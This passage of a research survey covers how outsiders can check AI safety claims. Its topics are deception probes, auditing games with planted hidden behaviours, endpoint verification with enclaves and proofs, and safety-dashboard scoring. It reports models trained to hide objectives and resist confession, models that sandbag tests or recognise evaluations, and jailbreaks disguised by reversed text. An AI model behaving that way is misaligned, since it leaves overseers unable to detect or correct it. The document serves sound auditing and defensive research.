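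Access to one hidden layer made a large difference here. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the AUROC was 0.90. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it to 0.98, and with that layer, 100 transcripts were enough to reach 0.92. The first visible layer added 0.13 on average, and each layer after it added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

The averages combine models with different results. With the reply text alone, the AUROC was 0.91 for Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral. Full access raised it by 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. Mistral was also the only model for which access to deeper layers kept improving the results and more transcripts could compensate for a lack of access to internals. A rule about access based on tests of one model might therefore be too strict or too lenient for another.

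The text-only scores probably understate what a black-box reviewer can do. The probe's only input was a compressed count of the word fragments in each reply, whereas a reviewer can follow an argument, look up facts and ask follow-up questions. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that other methods might do better with the same resources.

Their most important result for safety claims is that the probes were much worse at detecting lies unlike those in the training data. With full access and the most data, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. In one of the new settings, a user states a harmful purpose and the model picks a different answer from the one it would normally give. The probes did no better than guessing there, with scores of 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral. More training transcripts usually made performance on new lies slightly worse, and adding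 hidden layers did the same in the harmful-purpose setting. The probes may have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to deceive, which would be absent when a model lies for some other reason.

A detector that performs well on familiar lies can still raise many false alarms. Suppose 1% of a model's replies are lies, and the detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of honest replies. Its AUROC could be about 0.97. Out of 10,000 replies, it would flag 90 lies and 990 honest replies, so only about one in twelve flagged replies would be a lie.

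The first two tasks were very different from audits of commercial AI. Each classifier had three hidden layers with 56 units in total, took five numbers as input and learned from synthetic data. The third task used real language models but only one audit question, with examples from a benchmark. The performance maps also show the best of the 64 attempts, chosen by results on the test data, so every combination looks somewhat better than an auditor should expect. The researchers trained their probes on labelled examples of fairness gaps, swaps and lies, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem would not have.

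None of the experiments gave the auditor a model's weights or training data. Goyal and colleagues suggest adding both in future work, along with queries that depend on earlier answers.

### Auditing games

An auditing game, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and other teams try to discover it, is closer to a real investigation. In a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, the model's hidden objective was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scored its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Goyal and colleagues note that access to weights and training data led to the discovery, while the team limited to the API failed.

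Seth and Sankarapu take the game as evidence for the value of interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. But the team that failed lacked both the weights and the training data, so the game can't show which mattered more. One team's failure also doesn't establish that the task was impossible through an API.

Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and taught them not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

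With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the target model's internals. It had another model write many varied fragments of text, which the target then continued outside the usual chat format. The next two best tools also generated many varied inputs. These results support black-box testing, but a public chat site doesn't let users send raw text this way, so an ordinary user could expect a success rate closer to 35.5%.

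Tools that read or changed a model's internals gave mixed results. On the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, they made the agent slightly worse. One tool altered activations to make the target more honest, but the target often falsely admitted to misbehaviour. The agent then followed false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. On the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

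Part of the problem was the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which sometimes had the right evidence but failed to understand it. A more capable investigator might learn more from the same tools. Human auditors also struggled in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). They received five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on capability tests, a behaviour known as sandbagging. Even with access to internals, they judged only one model correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly accusing all three of the others. When they could also train the models, they judged two correctly. Five models are too few to estimate a success rate, and the opposing team had designed them to fool the auditors.

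All these games depend on planted behaviours, which may be easier or harder to find than ones that arise by accident. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that how a behaviour is planted affects the result. Training on documents about the behaviour can leave obvious traces in a model's activations, which makes an auditor's job easier. Training can also damage a model's general abilities. Across 19 models with planted quirks, one simple tool for reading activations worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Tests on planted quirks might therefore understate or overstate how well a tool would find natural ones in a real product.

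### Is behavioural evidence enough?

Seth and Sankarapu argue that laws and official guidelines increasingly rely on knowledge that behavioural tests can't provide. They reviewed 21 governance documents, including the EU AI Act and California's SB-53. For each, they compared the access its accepted evidence seems to require with the access independent evaluators routinely get, and they call the difference the "audit gap". In the seven cases they examined most closely, evaluators never had enough access to check every claim. Singapore's AI Verify came closest, because it turns broad principles into specific tests.

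Their argument is convincing for claims of absence, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective, because a model could pass every test and still have one. They somewhat overstate it when they say that governance "demands" such claims, since they accept that a company may satisfy the letter of a law with documentation or its own attestation. Readers may then take compliance as proof of something that nobody has checked.

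Apollo goes further, arguing that evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. It therefore wants outside evaluators to have a model's raw reasoning text, its activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and permission to train the model further. It also wants them to be able to suppress the model's awareness of tests. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found that some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased.

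Apollo runs such evaluations itself, so it would benefit from this access. Its assumption is a reasonable precaution, but it overstates the evidence, given how little Fable 5.1 changed when its prompt mentioned a benchmark. Apollo argues more persuasively that outsiders should get whatever access a company's own evaluators relied on. For example, outsiders with only an ordinary API cannot repeat a system card's test of how a model behaves when its awareness of being tested is suppressed.

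Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that this could weaken behavioural evidence about alignment, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company has tried to make its tests more realistic by basing them on real internal transcripts. However, OpenAI finds that an environment that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

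White-box access doesn't solve the problem of proving absence either. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged only 1% of honest ones. But Goyal and colleagues' probes, which were also almost perfect on familiar lies, did much worse on new ones. If a probe finds no deception in a new model, the model may be honest, or it may be deceiving in a way the probe wasn't trained to detect. Seth and Sankarapu concede that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap. They propose limiting the weight laws give to behavioural evidence and adding a few specific internal tests to the access companies already grant voluntarily.

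Goyal and colleagues found diminishing returns from seeing more layers, which suggests that such access could be narrow. On three of the four language models, the layer nearest the output provided almost all the lie-detection benefit of seeing every layer. A company could share that layer's activations and expose less of its technology than by sharing the weights. The auditor would still need enough transcripts, and would have to show that the probe works on kinds of lie absent from its training data. This restriction would also withhold the first hidden layer, which added useful evidence for catching swapped answers.

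Some claims about how a model behaves outside tests can't be checked with an API or a copy of its weights. Hsu and Arnesen compared test results with Codex logs and found that OpenAI's models respected warnings more often in real use than in tests. They studied the models' actions and reasoning text and didn't need activations. Outsiders would need privacy-protected records of real use to repeat the comparison.

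## Proving which model produced a result

Saved records and live queries are evidence about the model that produced the outputs, which may not be the model named in the claim. A developer may have tested an earlier version than the one it released. An endpoint, the web address where customers' programs send requests, may serve a changed, compressed or entirely different model under the same name.

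### Endpoints that serve something else

The best-documented cases involve resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where the answers come from. People use them where the official services are expensive or unavailable. The study found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review.

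They tested three of the services, each offering the same eight models, or 24 endpoints in all. A fingerprinting program called LLMmap sent each endpoint a set of questions and looked for the known model with the most similar answers. On 11 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model. On two of the services, the model advertised as "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small model with downloadable weights.

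In a trial on endpoints whose models the researchers knew, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the endpoints that served the advertised model and missed 5% of substitutions. At a 3% false-positive rate, 24 endpoints would produce about one false mismatch, not 11. But four of the mismatches don't look like cost-cutting, because the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same family as the advertised one, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini.

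The largest loss of accuracy occurred where the fingerprint matched the advertised model. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 83.82% of the questions in MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, through Google's own API and about 37% through each shadow service. LLMmap identified it as Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three. The sellers may have changed the model's settings, or the fingerprint may be wrong, and the data aren't enough to tell which. A researcher who had checked only the model's identity would have published a score that was far too low.

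Safety results changed too. When the researchers disguised harmful requests by reversing their characters, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness on the official API and about 0.67 on the shadow services. A reviewer using a shadow service would have thought Google's model safer than it was. Buying directly from the developer avoids the reseller, but the developer can also change the model without renaming it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

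### Comparing an endpoint with a reference

An outsider who has a trusted copy of a model can test whether an endpoint behaves like it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for this that needs only text outputs.

The auditor first chooses some prompts, which in the main experiment were 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue. Using the same settings, the auditor collects about ten continuations of each fragment from the trusted copy and ten from the endpoint, which gives 250 from each. A single pair of answers would show little, because a model normally gives different answers to the same prompt.

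Next, the auditor measures how similar the answers are by counting the positions at which two continuations of the same prompt have the same token. The auditor averages this count over pairs of reference answers, pairs of endpoint answers, and pairs with one answer from each group. The distance between the groups is the first average plus the second, minus twice the third. Suppose answers within each group agree at 10 positions on average. If answers from different groups also agree at 10, the distance is 10 + 10 − 20 = 0. If they agree at only 8, the distance is 10 + 10 − 16 = 4.

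Two groups of answers from the same model will also differ slightly by chance. To find out how much, the auditor draws two groups from the trusted copy and calculates the distance between them, repeating this 1,000 times in this study. If the distance between the endpoint's answers and the trusted copy's is larger than 95% of these distances, the auditor rejects the assumption that the two models give the same distribution of answers. An endpoint running the same model as the trusted copy will therefore fail about one test in twenty.

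With ten answers per prompt, the test detected alterations such as compression and watermarking with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much worse at distinguishing 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones, a difference that most users would accept.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied a stricter version to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and flagged 11, at a cost of less than $1 per audit. Some of the flagged endpoints were as far from Meta's weights as a different company's model would have been. Co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this conflict. The code and a large set of outputs are public, so others can check the method.

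A rejection means only that the outputs differ on the prompts and settings tested. The cause could be compression, fine-tuning, a hidden system prompt, a different sampling temperature or a software bug, and the model could be more or less safe as a result. A pass also applies only to the prompts and settings tested. Zhang and colleagues ran the same test on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and all three shadow services passed on competition mathematics but failed on two sets of harmful requests. Someone checking a claim about harmful requests should therefore compare answers to that kind of request.

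### Small changes and random variation

Compression, or quantization, stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory and computing time. It is an obvious way for a provider to cut costs, and it is hard to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell the outputs of four models from those of their 8-bit versions. Accuracy ranged from 48.70% to 51.65%, no better than guessing. They also tried the test by Gao and colleagues on a provider that mixes answers from the original and compressed models. When 20% of the answers came from the compressed model, the test flagged the provider no more often than it would an honest one.

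An auditor can often remove the randomness by setting an endpoint to choose the most likely token every time, but its answers may still differ from those of a local copy, even though in theory they should be identical. Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 queries on two models, and the answers from commercial services never exactly matched their own. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, explains that rounding errors depend on the software, how many requests the hardware processes together and the order in which it adds numbers. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and every later token may then change as well.

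Token probabilities reveal smaller differences, but many providers don't supply them. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

Newer tests try to separate honest variation from cheating. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses the fact that a change of settings makes all the answers slightly more or less typical, while occasional substitution adds a few answers that would be very unlikely from the advertised model. Detection also depends on the question. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a provider secretly uses a 4-bit version of a small Qwen model for 10% of requests. With a question that has many plausible answers, the test flagged the compressed version 42% of the time, and an auditor would need about 72 queries to detect the substitution. With a more predictable question, the test flagged it only 6% of the time, barely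 above the false-alarm rate of 5%.

All these tests need a reference to compare against. Anyone can download Llama's weights, but only the developer has the weights of a closed model. Outsiders can compare a reseller with the developer's API, or the API's current answers with its earlier ones, but they need the developer's help to compare the API with the model described in the system card.

### Four ways to bind a result to a model

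If the developer cooperates, outsiders can get stronger evidence than a statistical comparison. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on verification, reports that proving which model version is running appears feasible with current methods. An auditor could use that proof to check whether the model in use is the one that outside evaluators tested.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Whom or what a reader must trust |
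|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Weights, test and transcripts | A short hash of each | The developer, about which model ran |
| Secure hardware | Encrypted weights and test | A result with a signed attestation | The hardware's maker |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Committed weights and a prompt | An answer and a proof | The cryptography and the checking software |
| Recomputation | Weights, prompts, settings and saved answers | Agreement or disagreement on a sample | Whoever repeats the computation |

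### Commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and finding a second file with the same string is practically impossible. A developer can publish hashes of the weights, the test questions and the transcripts while keeping the files private. If the developer later shows an auditor one of these files, the auditor can recompute its hash and compare it with the published one to see whether the file has changed.

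Hashing takes little computation, since a computer reads each file only once. A developer with thousands of transcripts can hash each one, then hash the hashes in pairs until a single string remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the developer reveal one transcript later and show that it belongs to the original set.

Publishing a hash of some weights beside a hash of some transcripts doesn't show that those weights produced those transcripts. A developer could publish the hash of one model and run the test on another.

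### Secure hardware

Secure hardware can link a result to the model that produced it. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a computer that its operator cannot read or alter. The hardware uses a key that nobody can extract to sign an attestation, a statement of which program the enclave loaded.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that runs safety benchmarks this way on Amazon's cloud. It used ordinary processors to run a version of Llama 3.1 8B compressed to 4 bits, handling 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU) handled 202 tokens a second at $0.12 per 100,000, so the prototype cost about 48 times as much. The paper's introduction gives this ratio as 21.7, but that figure leaves out the extra cost of the enclave.

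Most of the overhead came from not using a GPU. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on an Nvidia H100 GPU with its secure mode on, and throughput fell by less than 3% when the machine handled 64 requests at once. Attestation may therefore add little overhead for a model that fits on one such GPU. The largest models need many GPUs, but when Schnabl and colleagues wrote, the secure mode did not support using several together.

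To deal with the size limit, an enclave compresses the model and attests that the small version came from the large one. This doesn't prove that the two behave alike. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the compressed model scored 51.4% and the uncompressed one 58.9%. A safety score for the compressed version would likewise be weak evidence about the original.

Readers also have to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that this includes trusting its secret keys, firmware and defences against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. But a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model or the test.

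### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows, without revealing the weights, that the weights a provider committed to produced a given answer. The provider expresses the model's computation as a huge set of equations and commits to the intermediate values. It must then answer random challenges about those values. It derives the challenges from a hash of its commitments, so it cannot pick easy ones. If the provider cheated on any step, the check almost certainly fails. The person checking needs only the commitment to the weights, the prompt, the answer and the proof.

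*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed packaging such proofs to certify whole benchmark results. The computation required was the main obstacle for large models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters.

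FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, proves about 110 tokens a second for the same model on one H100, or 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. The article also reports that each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor with 24 threads, and that generating a proof takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as processing the same text normally.

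The main difficulty is that FlashProve proves the output of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary rounding is too unpredictable to prove exactly. Solberg reports that this version's preferred token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. If differences at the lower rate were independent, fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies of 100 tokens would match throughout. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched throughout. An honest provider that serves the ordinary model therefore can't prove its replies under the strict rule, and a looser rule that accepts them gives a weaker guarantee.

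FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, too few for most agent tests, and its main benchmark checked only one generated token per request. The team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to prove FlashProve's protocol sound, but the proof doesn't cover the fast checking software. Anthropic has not announced that it uses FlashProve in its commercial services.

Solberg's system, Sable, avoids the mismatch by requiring the provider to serve the whole-number version. It proves a 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds, for about 6.4 cents, and covers every generated token. Solberg found that whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. These tests didn't measure refusals, so a developer would have to repeat its safety tests on the version it serves. For now, Sable suits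 only models with public weights, because its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights.

Song's system does not change the provider's normal software. It checks random parts of the computation, allowing for rounding. Under the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. This limit may be adequate for catching a provider that routes whole requests to a cheaper model, but it is far too loose for a safety claim, since changing a few words can turn harmful help into a refusal. Lowering it to 10% of tokens would make each proof about 6.6 times as expensive.

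### Recomputation

Someone with the weights can instead rerun some of the prompts on a trusted machine and compare the answers. *DiFR* (2025) handles rounding differences by using the same random seed as the original run, so an honest rerun chooses nearly the same tokens. It reliably detects a wrongly configured model from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, though at that size it verifies the batch as a whole and not each answer. A variant that also compares activations can detect small compression errors from a single token.

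Recomputing the sampled answers takes roughly as much compute as generating them the first time. If a developer has replaced 10 harmful answers in a record of 1,000 with harmless ones, an auditor who recomputes 100 answers at random has about a 65% chance of including at least one replacement. Recomputing 300 raises the chance to about 97%. The auditor would need the more sensitive variant or a long enough answer to recognise a single replacement.

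Song notes that customers of closed models can't do this, because they don't have the weights or the full prompt and seed. An evaluator inside the company or a government institute could, but the public would have to trust that organisation and its machines.

A provider can also commit to all the intermediate values of a run and reveal only those an auditor picks at random. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), making the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and checking the revealed values took 12.44 milliseconds. A full proof for Llama 2 7B with an older system, zkLLM, took 388.3 seconds. The newer method is faster because it checks only a small part of the computation, so any single check may miss cheating elsewhere.

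### The example claim in an enclave

Under the protocol of Schnabl and colleagues, an audit of the "fewer than 1%" claim could go as follows.

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on 1,000 requests and a grading program, which they keep secret from the developer.
2. An enclave starts from a public program and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement that this program created this key, and both the developer and the auditor check the signature.
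3. The developer encrypts the model with that key and uploads it, and the auditor does the same with the test. Neither can read the other's files. Because the claim covers the model with safeguards on, the developer's package has to include the filters and the system prompt.
4. The enclave hashes both packages, runs the test and finds 4 harmful answers, a rate of 0.4%. If the requests are independent, this supports a rate below 1% with 95% confidence.
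5. The hardware signs a statement linking the hashes to the result, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
6. When a customer later opens a session, a new enclave loads the model, checks its hash against the log and signs each answer. The customer can then confirm that the answers came from the model that scored 0.4%.

If each request used 500 tokens, the test would take the prototype about 75 hours and cost about $29, even though the model is far smaller than the leading ones. FlashProve could prove 1,000 requests of 1,024 tokens each from Llama 4 Maverick in about 2.6 hours on one H100. Those proofs would cover only the model's answers, so a separate filter would need its own proof.

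### What remains unproved

The hardware would also sign a result from 1,000 easy requests, and it can't confirm that the grading program correctly identifies harmful help. The protocol makes the grading harder to check than usual because only the total leaves the enclave, so nobody outside can regrade the answers. The auditor could have the enclave return encrypted transcripts and publish their hash, but the developer would have to agree.

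The log doesn't prove that the developer disclosed every run. The developer could test ten versions privately and submit the best one, or cut the enclave's connection before a bad result reached the log. Recording the start of each audit in the log would expose an interrupted run, but not the private tests.

A customer who has confirmed the hash knows only that the same files are running. The model may still behave differently in real use if it recognised the test, has new tools or is in a longer conversation. The hash also has to cover every model that might answer. Claude Fable 5 passes some requests to Opus 4.8, so an attestation for Fable 5's weights alone would not cover those answers. The guarantee applies only to sessions that carry an attestation, so a provider could offer those sessions to auditors and serve everyone else a different model.

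## How a public dashboard turns test results into safety ratings

Most people who want to know how safe a model is are more likely to look at a dashboard that turns many test results into a grade than to open a transcript or check an attestation. The people who build the dashboard choose the tests, decide how to combine the scores and set the grade boundaries, and each choice can change which model looks safest.

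The Systemic Risk Index, which the research group EuroSafeAI released in September 2026, is a good dashboard to examine because its code, data and results are public. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) describe how they graded 18 models from nine companies in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. In their published overview, Anthropic ranks first with a B+ (73.5 out of 100) and Mistral last with an F+ (17.9).

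### From benchmarks to risk categories

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the risk of harm that spreads across society, but it does not specify the tests. The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. The Index gives a grade for each risk.

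Emmerson and colleagues linked public benchmarks to specific harms, and those harms to the four risks. They kept the 19 benchmarks they thought gave the clearest evidence. They then removed near-duplicate questions and capped the number from each benchmark, which left 1,188 questions, or about 63 per benchmark.

The coverage is very uneven. The manipulation grade combines eleven sets of results, the cyber grade three and the CBRN grade two, while the loss-of-control grade depends on just one. Three more sets appear on the dashboard as "diagnostic" and don't count towards any grade. (These add up to 20 because some sets reuse the same benchmark.)

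The published numbers fit a calculation in which each risk score is the unweighted average of its benchmark scores, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the four risk scores. The single loss-of-control benchmark therefore determines a quarter of the overall score, as much as all eleven manipulation results together.

In that benchmark, a model answers multiple-choice questions such as whether it would like more power or resources, whether it wants to keep existing, and whether it would join other AIs against its human operators. Anthropic's B+ for loss of control therefore reflects its models' answers about themselves and is not evidence of how they behave when someone tries to shut them down.

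Some of the manipulation benchmarks are also only loosely related to the risk described in the Code, which is AI that distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. In one benchmark, the model names a country's role models, and in another it rates political leaders. These tests may reveal political bias, but a biased model is not necessarily good at manipulating people. The PersuSafety benchmark, in which the model is told to persuade someone for an unethical purpose, is much closer to the Code's description. Emmerson and colleagues accept that experts could reasonably disagree about which benchmarks belong under which risk.

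### Rewording the prompts and adding a setting

A model may have seen public benchmark questions during training, so the Index runs each item as published for comparison but leaves that result out of the grade. The graded versions include four kinds of alteration: a paraphrase, a switch between formal and casual language, a reframing (such as asking the model to "list the steps for" the same request), and a follow-up that asks the model to reconsider its answer.

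The Index also places each request in a simulated deployment. Another model, Hermes 4 70B, writes a system prompt, background documents and a new version of the request that fits them. Emmerson and colleagues chose this model partly because it rarely refuses.

None of the four simpler alterations moved a model's average score by more than 3.5 points from its result on the published wording. This could mean that the models hadn't memorised the benchmarks, or that the alterations were too mild to expose memorisation. The simulated deployments had a larger effect, raising some scores and lowering others. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 85.0 on the reworded prompts to 90.7 in the deployments, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 69.0 to 51.5.

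It is hard to know how closely these deployments resemble real use. In the worked example, Llama 4 Maverick refuses a bare request for propaganda against feminist movements but complies when the request comes from a fictional political consultant. But the system prompt in that example tells the model to work without ethical constraints, which clearly encouraged it to comply. The instructions for writing the deployments had banned rules of conduct because they would influence the result. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, warns that model-written tests can be unreliable.

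A human rater compared 96 of the altered prompts with the originals, without knowing how they had been altered, and judged that 80 (83%) still tested the same harm. With a sample this small, the true share could easily be anywhere from 75% to 90%. The result varied by risk, from 23 of 24 prompts for loss of control to 16 of 24 for manipulation. For manipulation, only half of the paraphrases and changes of register still tested the original harm. The rater did not check the reframed prompts or the requests to reconsider.

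### Grading the answers

When a benchmark has a correct answer or a fixed scoring rule, the software uses it to score the model's answer. Otherwise, two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, independently grade the answer using the benchmark's grading instructions.

Emmerson and colleagues compared the model judges with two human raters and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. The humans agreed with the model judges about as well as they agreed with each other. Kappa was 0.82 between the two humans, 0.78 between the humans and GPT-5.6 Luna, and 0.79 between the humans and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was 0.83 between the two models, measured across 12,039 answers.

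The comparison with humans used only 95 answers, and its results for individual risks are less reassuring. On manipulation, which accounts for more than half of the answers that both models graded, kappa between GPT-5.6 Luna and the humans was 0.66, compared with 0.79 between the humans. The perfect agreement on loss of control is based on only five answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused to grade 12 of the sampled answers, 10 of them about CBRN weapons. If it refused as often in the full run, many CBRN grades came from only one judge.

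The two judges come from the two companies at the top of the ranking. That doesn't show they favoured their own companies' models, but the agreement figures can't rule it out because they don't separate answers by developer. Adding a judge from a third company would be an easy way to check.

### Average and worst case

The dashboard lets users switch between two ways of combining the grades. Suppose two models each receive three harmful requests in three versions. Every refusal scores 100 and every harmful answer scores 0.

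| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100, 100, 0 | 100, 0, 100 | 100, 100, 100 | 78 | 33 |
| Model B | 0, 0, 0 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 | 67 | 67 |

The average counts all nine of each model's answers. Model A gave seven safe ones and Model B six, so A looks safer. The worst-case score takes the lowest result for each request and averages those three numbers. Model A gave harmful help on at least one version of two requests, while Model B did so for only one request, so B looks safer on this score. The average is more relevant to a user who asks once, while the worst-case score is more relevant to someone who keeps rephrasing a request until it works.

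The name "worst case" is slightly misleading because the score is still an average over requests. Both models gave at least one harmful answer, so each model's lowest score in the table is 0.

Under this rule, each of the 18 models lost between 14 and 37 points. The table shows five of them, including those with the smallest and largest losses.

| Model | Reworded prompts | Simulated deployments | Average | Worst case | Fall |
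|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0 | 90.7 | 87.9 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.8 | 75.0 | 77.4 | 59.3 | 18.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.5 | 66.2 | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.0 | 51.5 | 60.3 | 30.8 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |

Llama 3.1 8B scores less than a tenth of a point above Gemma 4 31B on average, but more than 14 points below it in the worst case. Llama's failures are spread over many more requests, but a reader who saw only the averages would think the two models equally safe.

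The whole fall can't be attributed to wording, because random variation in a model's answers also lowers its worst-case score. A model that gives a harmful answer 10% of the time at random, however the user phrases the request, has an average score of 90. If each request comes in five versions, the chance that all five answers are safe is 0.9^5, or 59%, so its worst-case score is 59. That is 31 points below its average, even though wording has no effect on the model. Emmerson and colleagues could separate the two causes by sending the same wording five times and measuring how far the score falls.

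Faulty rewording can also lower the worst-case score. If such faults are independent and occur at the rates found in the human check, about 42% of items would have at least one paraphrase, change of register or change of deployment that no longer tests the original harm. If the new version is harmless, a helpful answer may be counted as a failure, which then sets the item's worst-case score. The average is less sensitive to such errors because it also counts the other versions.

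### Adjusting for capability

A highly capable model that agrees to help an attacker may do more damage than a weak one that also agrees. Users of the dashboard can take this into account with a slider that combines the safety score s with a capability score c, both out of 100:

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

The capability score comes from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of model ability, and the user sets its weight, w. Only the safety score counts at w = 0, and only capability counts at w = 1, where a more capable model always gets a worse score.

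If one model has s = 80 and c = 60, and another has s = 60 and c = 20, the first leads by 80 to 60 at w = 0. At w = 0.5, each score is the square root of s × (100 − c), so the first model gets √(80 × 40), or about 57, and the second gets √(60 × 80), or about 69. The order changes at about w = 0.29, although the behaviour of both models stays the same.

The right weight depends on how much someone worries about capability in itself, so no experiment can determine it. General capability is also a rough measure of danger. Vanschoren points out that high capability doesn't necessarily mean high risk, and that a model below the frontier can still help with a cyberattack or a weapon. Moving the slider shows whether a ranking depends on this judgment, but a user who settles on one position is making that judgment without new evidence.

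Concordia AI, which runs a risk-monitoring platform in China, avoids choosing a weight. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, it identifies the models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Both models in the example above would be on that list, since the first is more capable and the second is less safe. The method doesn't rank them against each other, which seems right when the evidence doesn't settle their order.

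### How an average can hide a serious weakness

Averaging across different risks creates another problem, because a good result on one can make up for a terrible result on another. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives a short proof that choosing better weights can't prevent this. The paper is about software that reads invoices and bank statements, but the proof applies to any weighted average.

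Suppose scores from 0 to 1 are averaged using positive weights that add up to 1, and one critical score has weight v. System A gets 0 on the critical score and 1 on everything else, so its average is 1 − v. System B gets b on every score, so its average is b. Since v is less than 1, b can always be set above 0 but below 1 − v, which gives A the higher average even though it is worse on the critical score.

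The Index weights its four risks equally. A model that scored 0 on CBRN weapons and 100 on the other three would get 75, a B+, and would outrank a model that scored 74 on all four.

The real results include less extreme cases. OpenAI is well ahead of xAI overall, at 67.5 to 59.6, but slightly behind on cyber offence, at 67.9 to 71.2. Google's B− for CBRN averages two very different worst-case scores. Google scored 97.2, an A+, on HarmBench, which uses direct requests for help with chemical or biological harm. It scored 24.6, a D−, on SOSBench, whose requests are specific enough to be useful in practice. Someone worried about weapons would want to know about the D−, but couldn't infer it from the B−.

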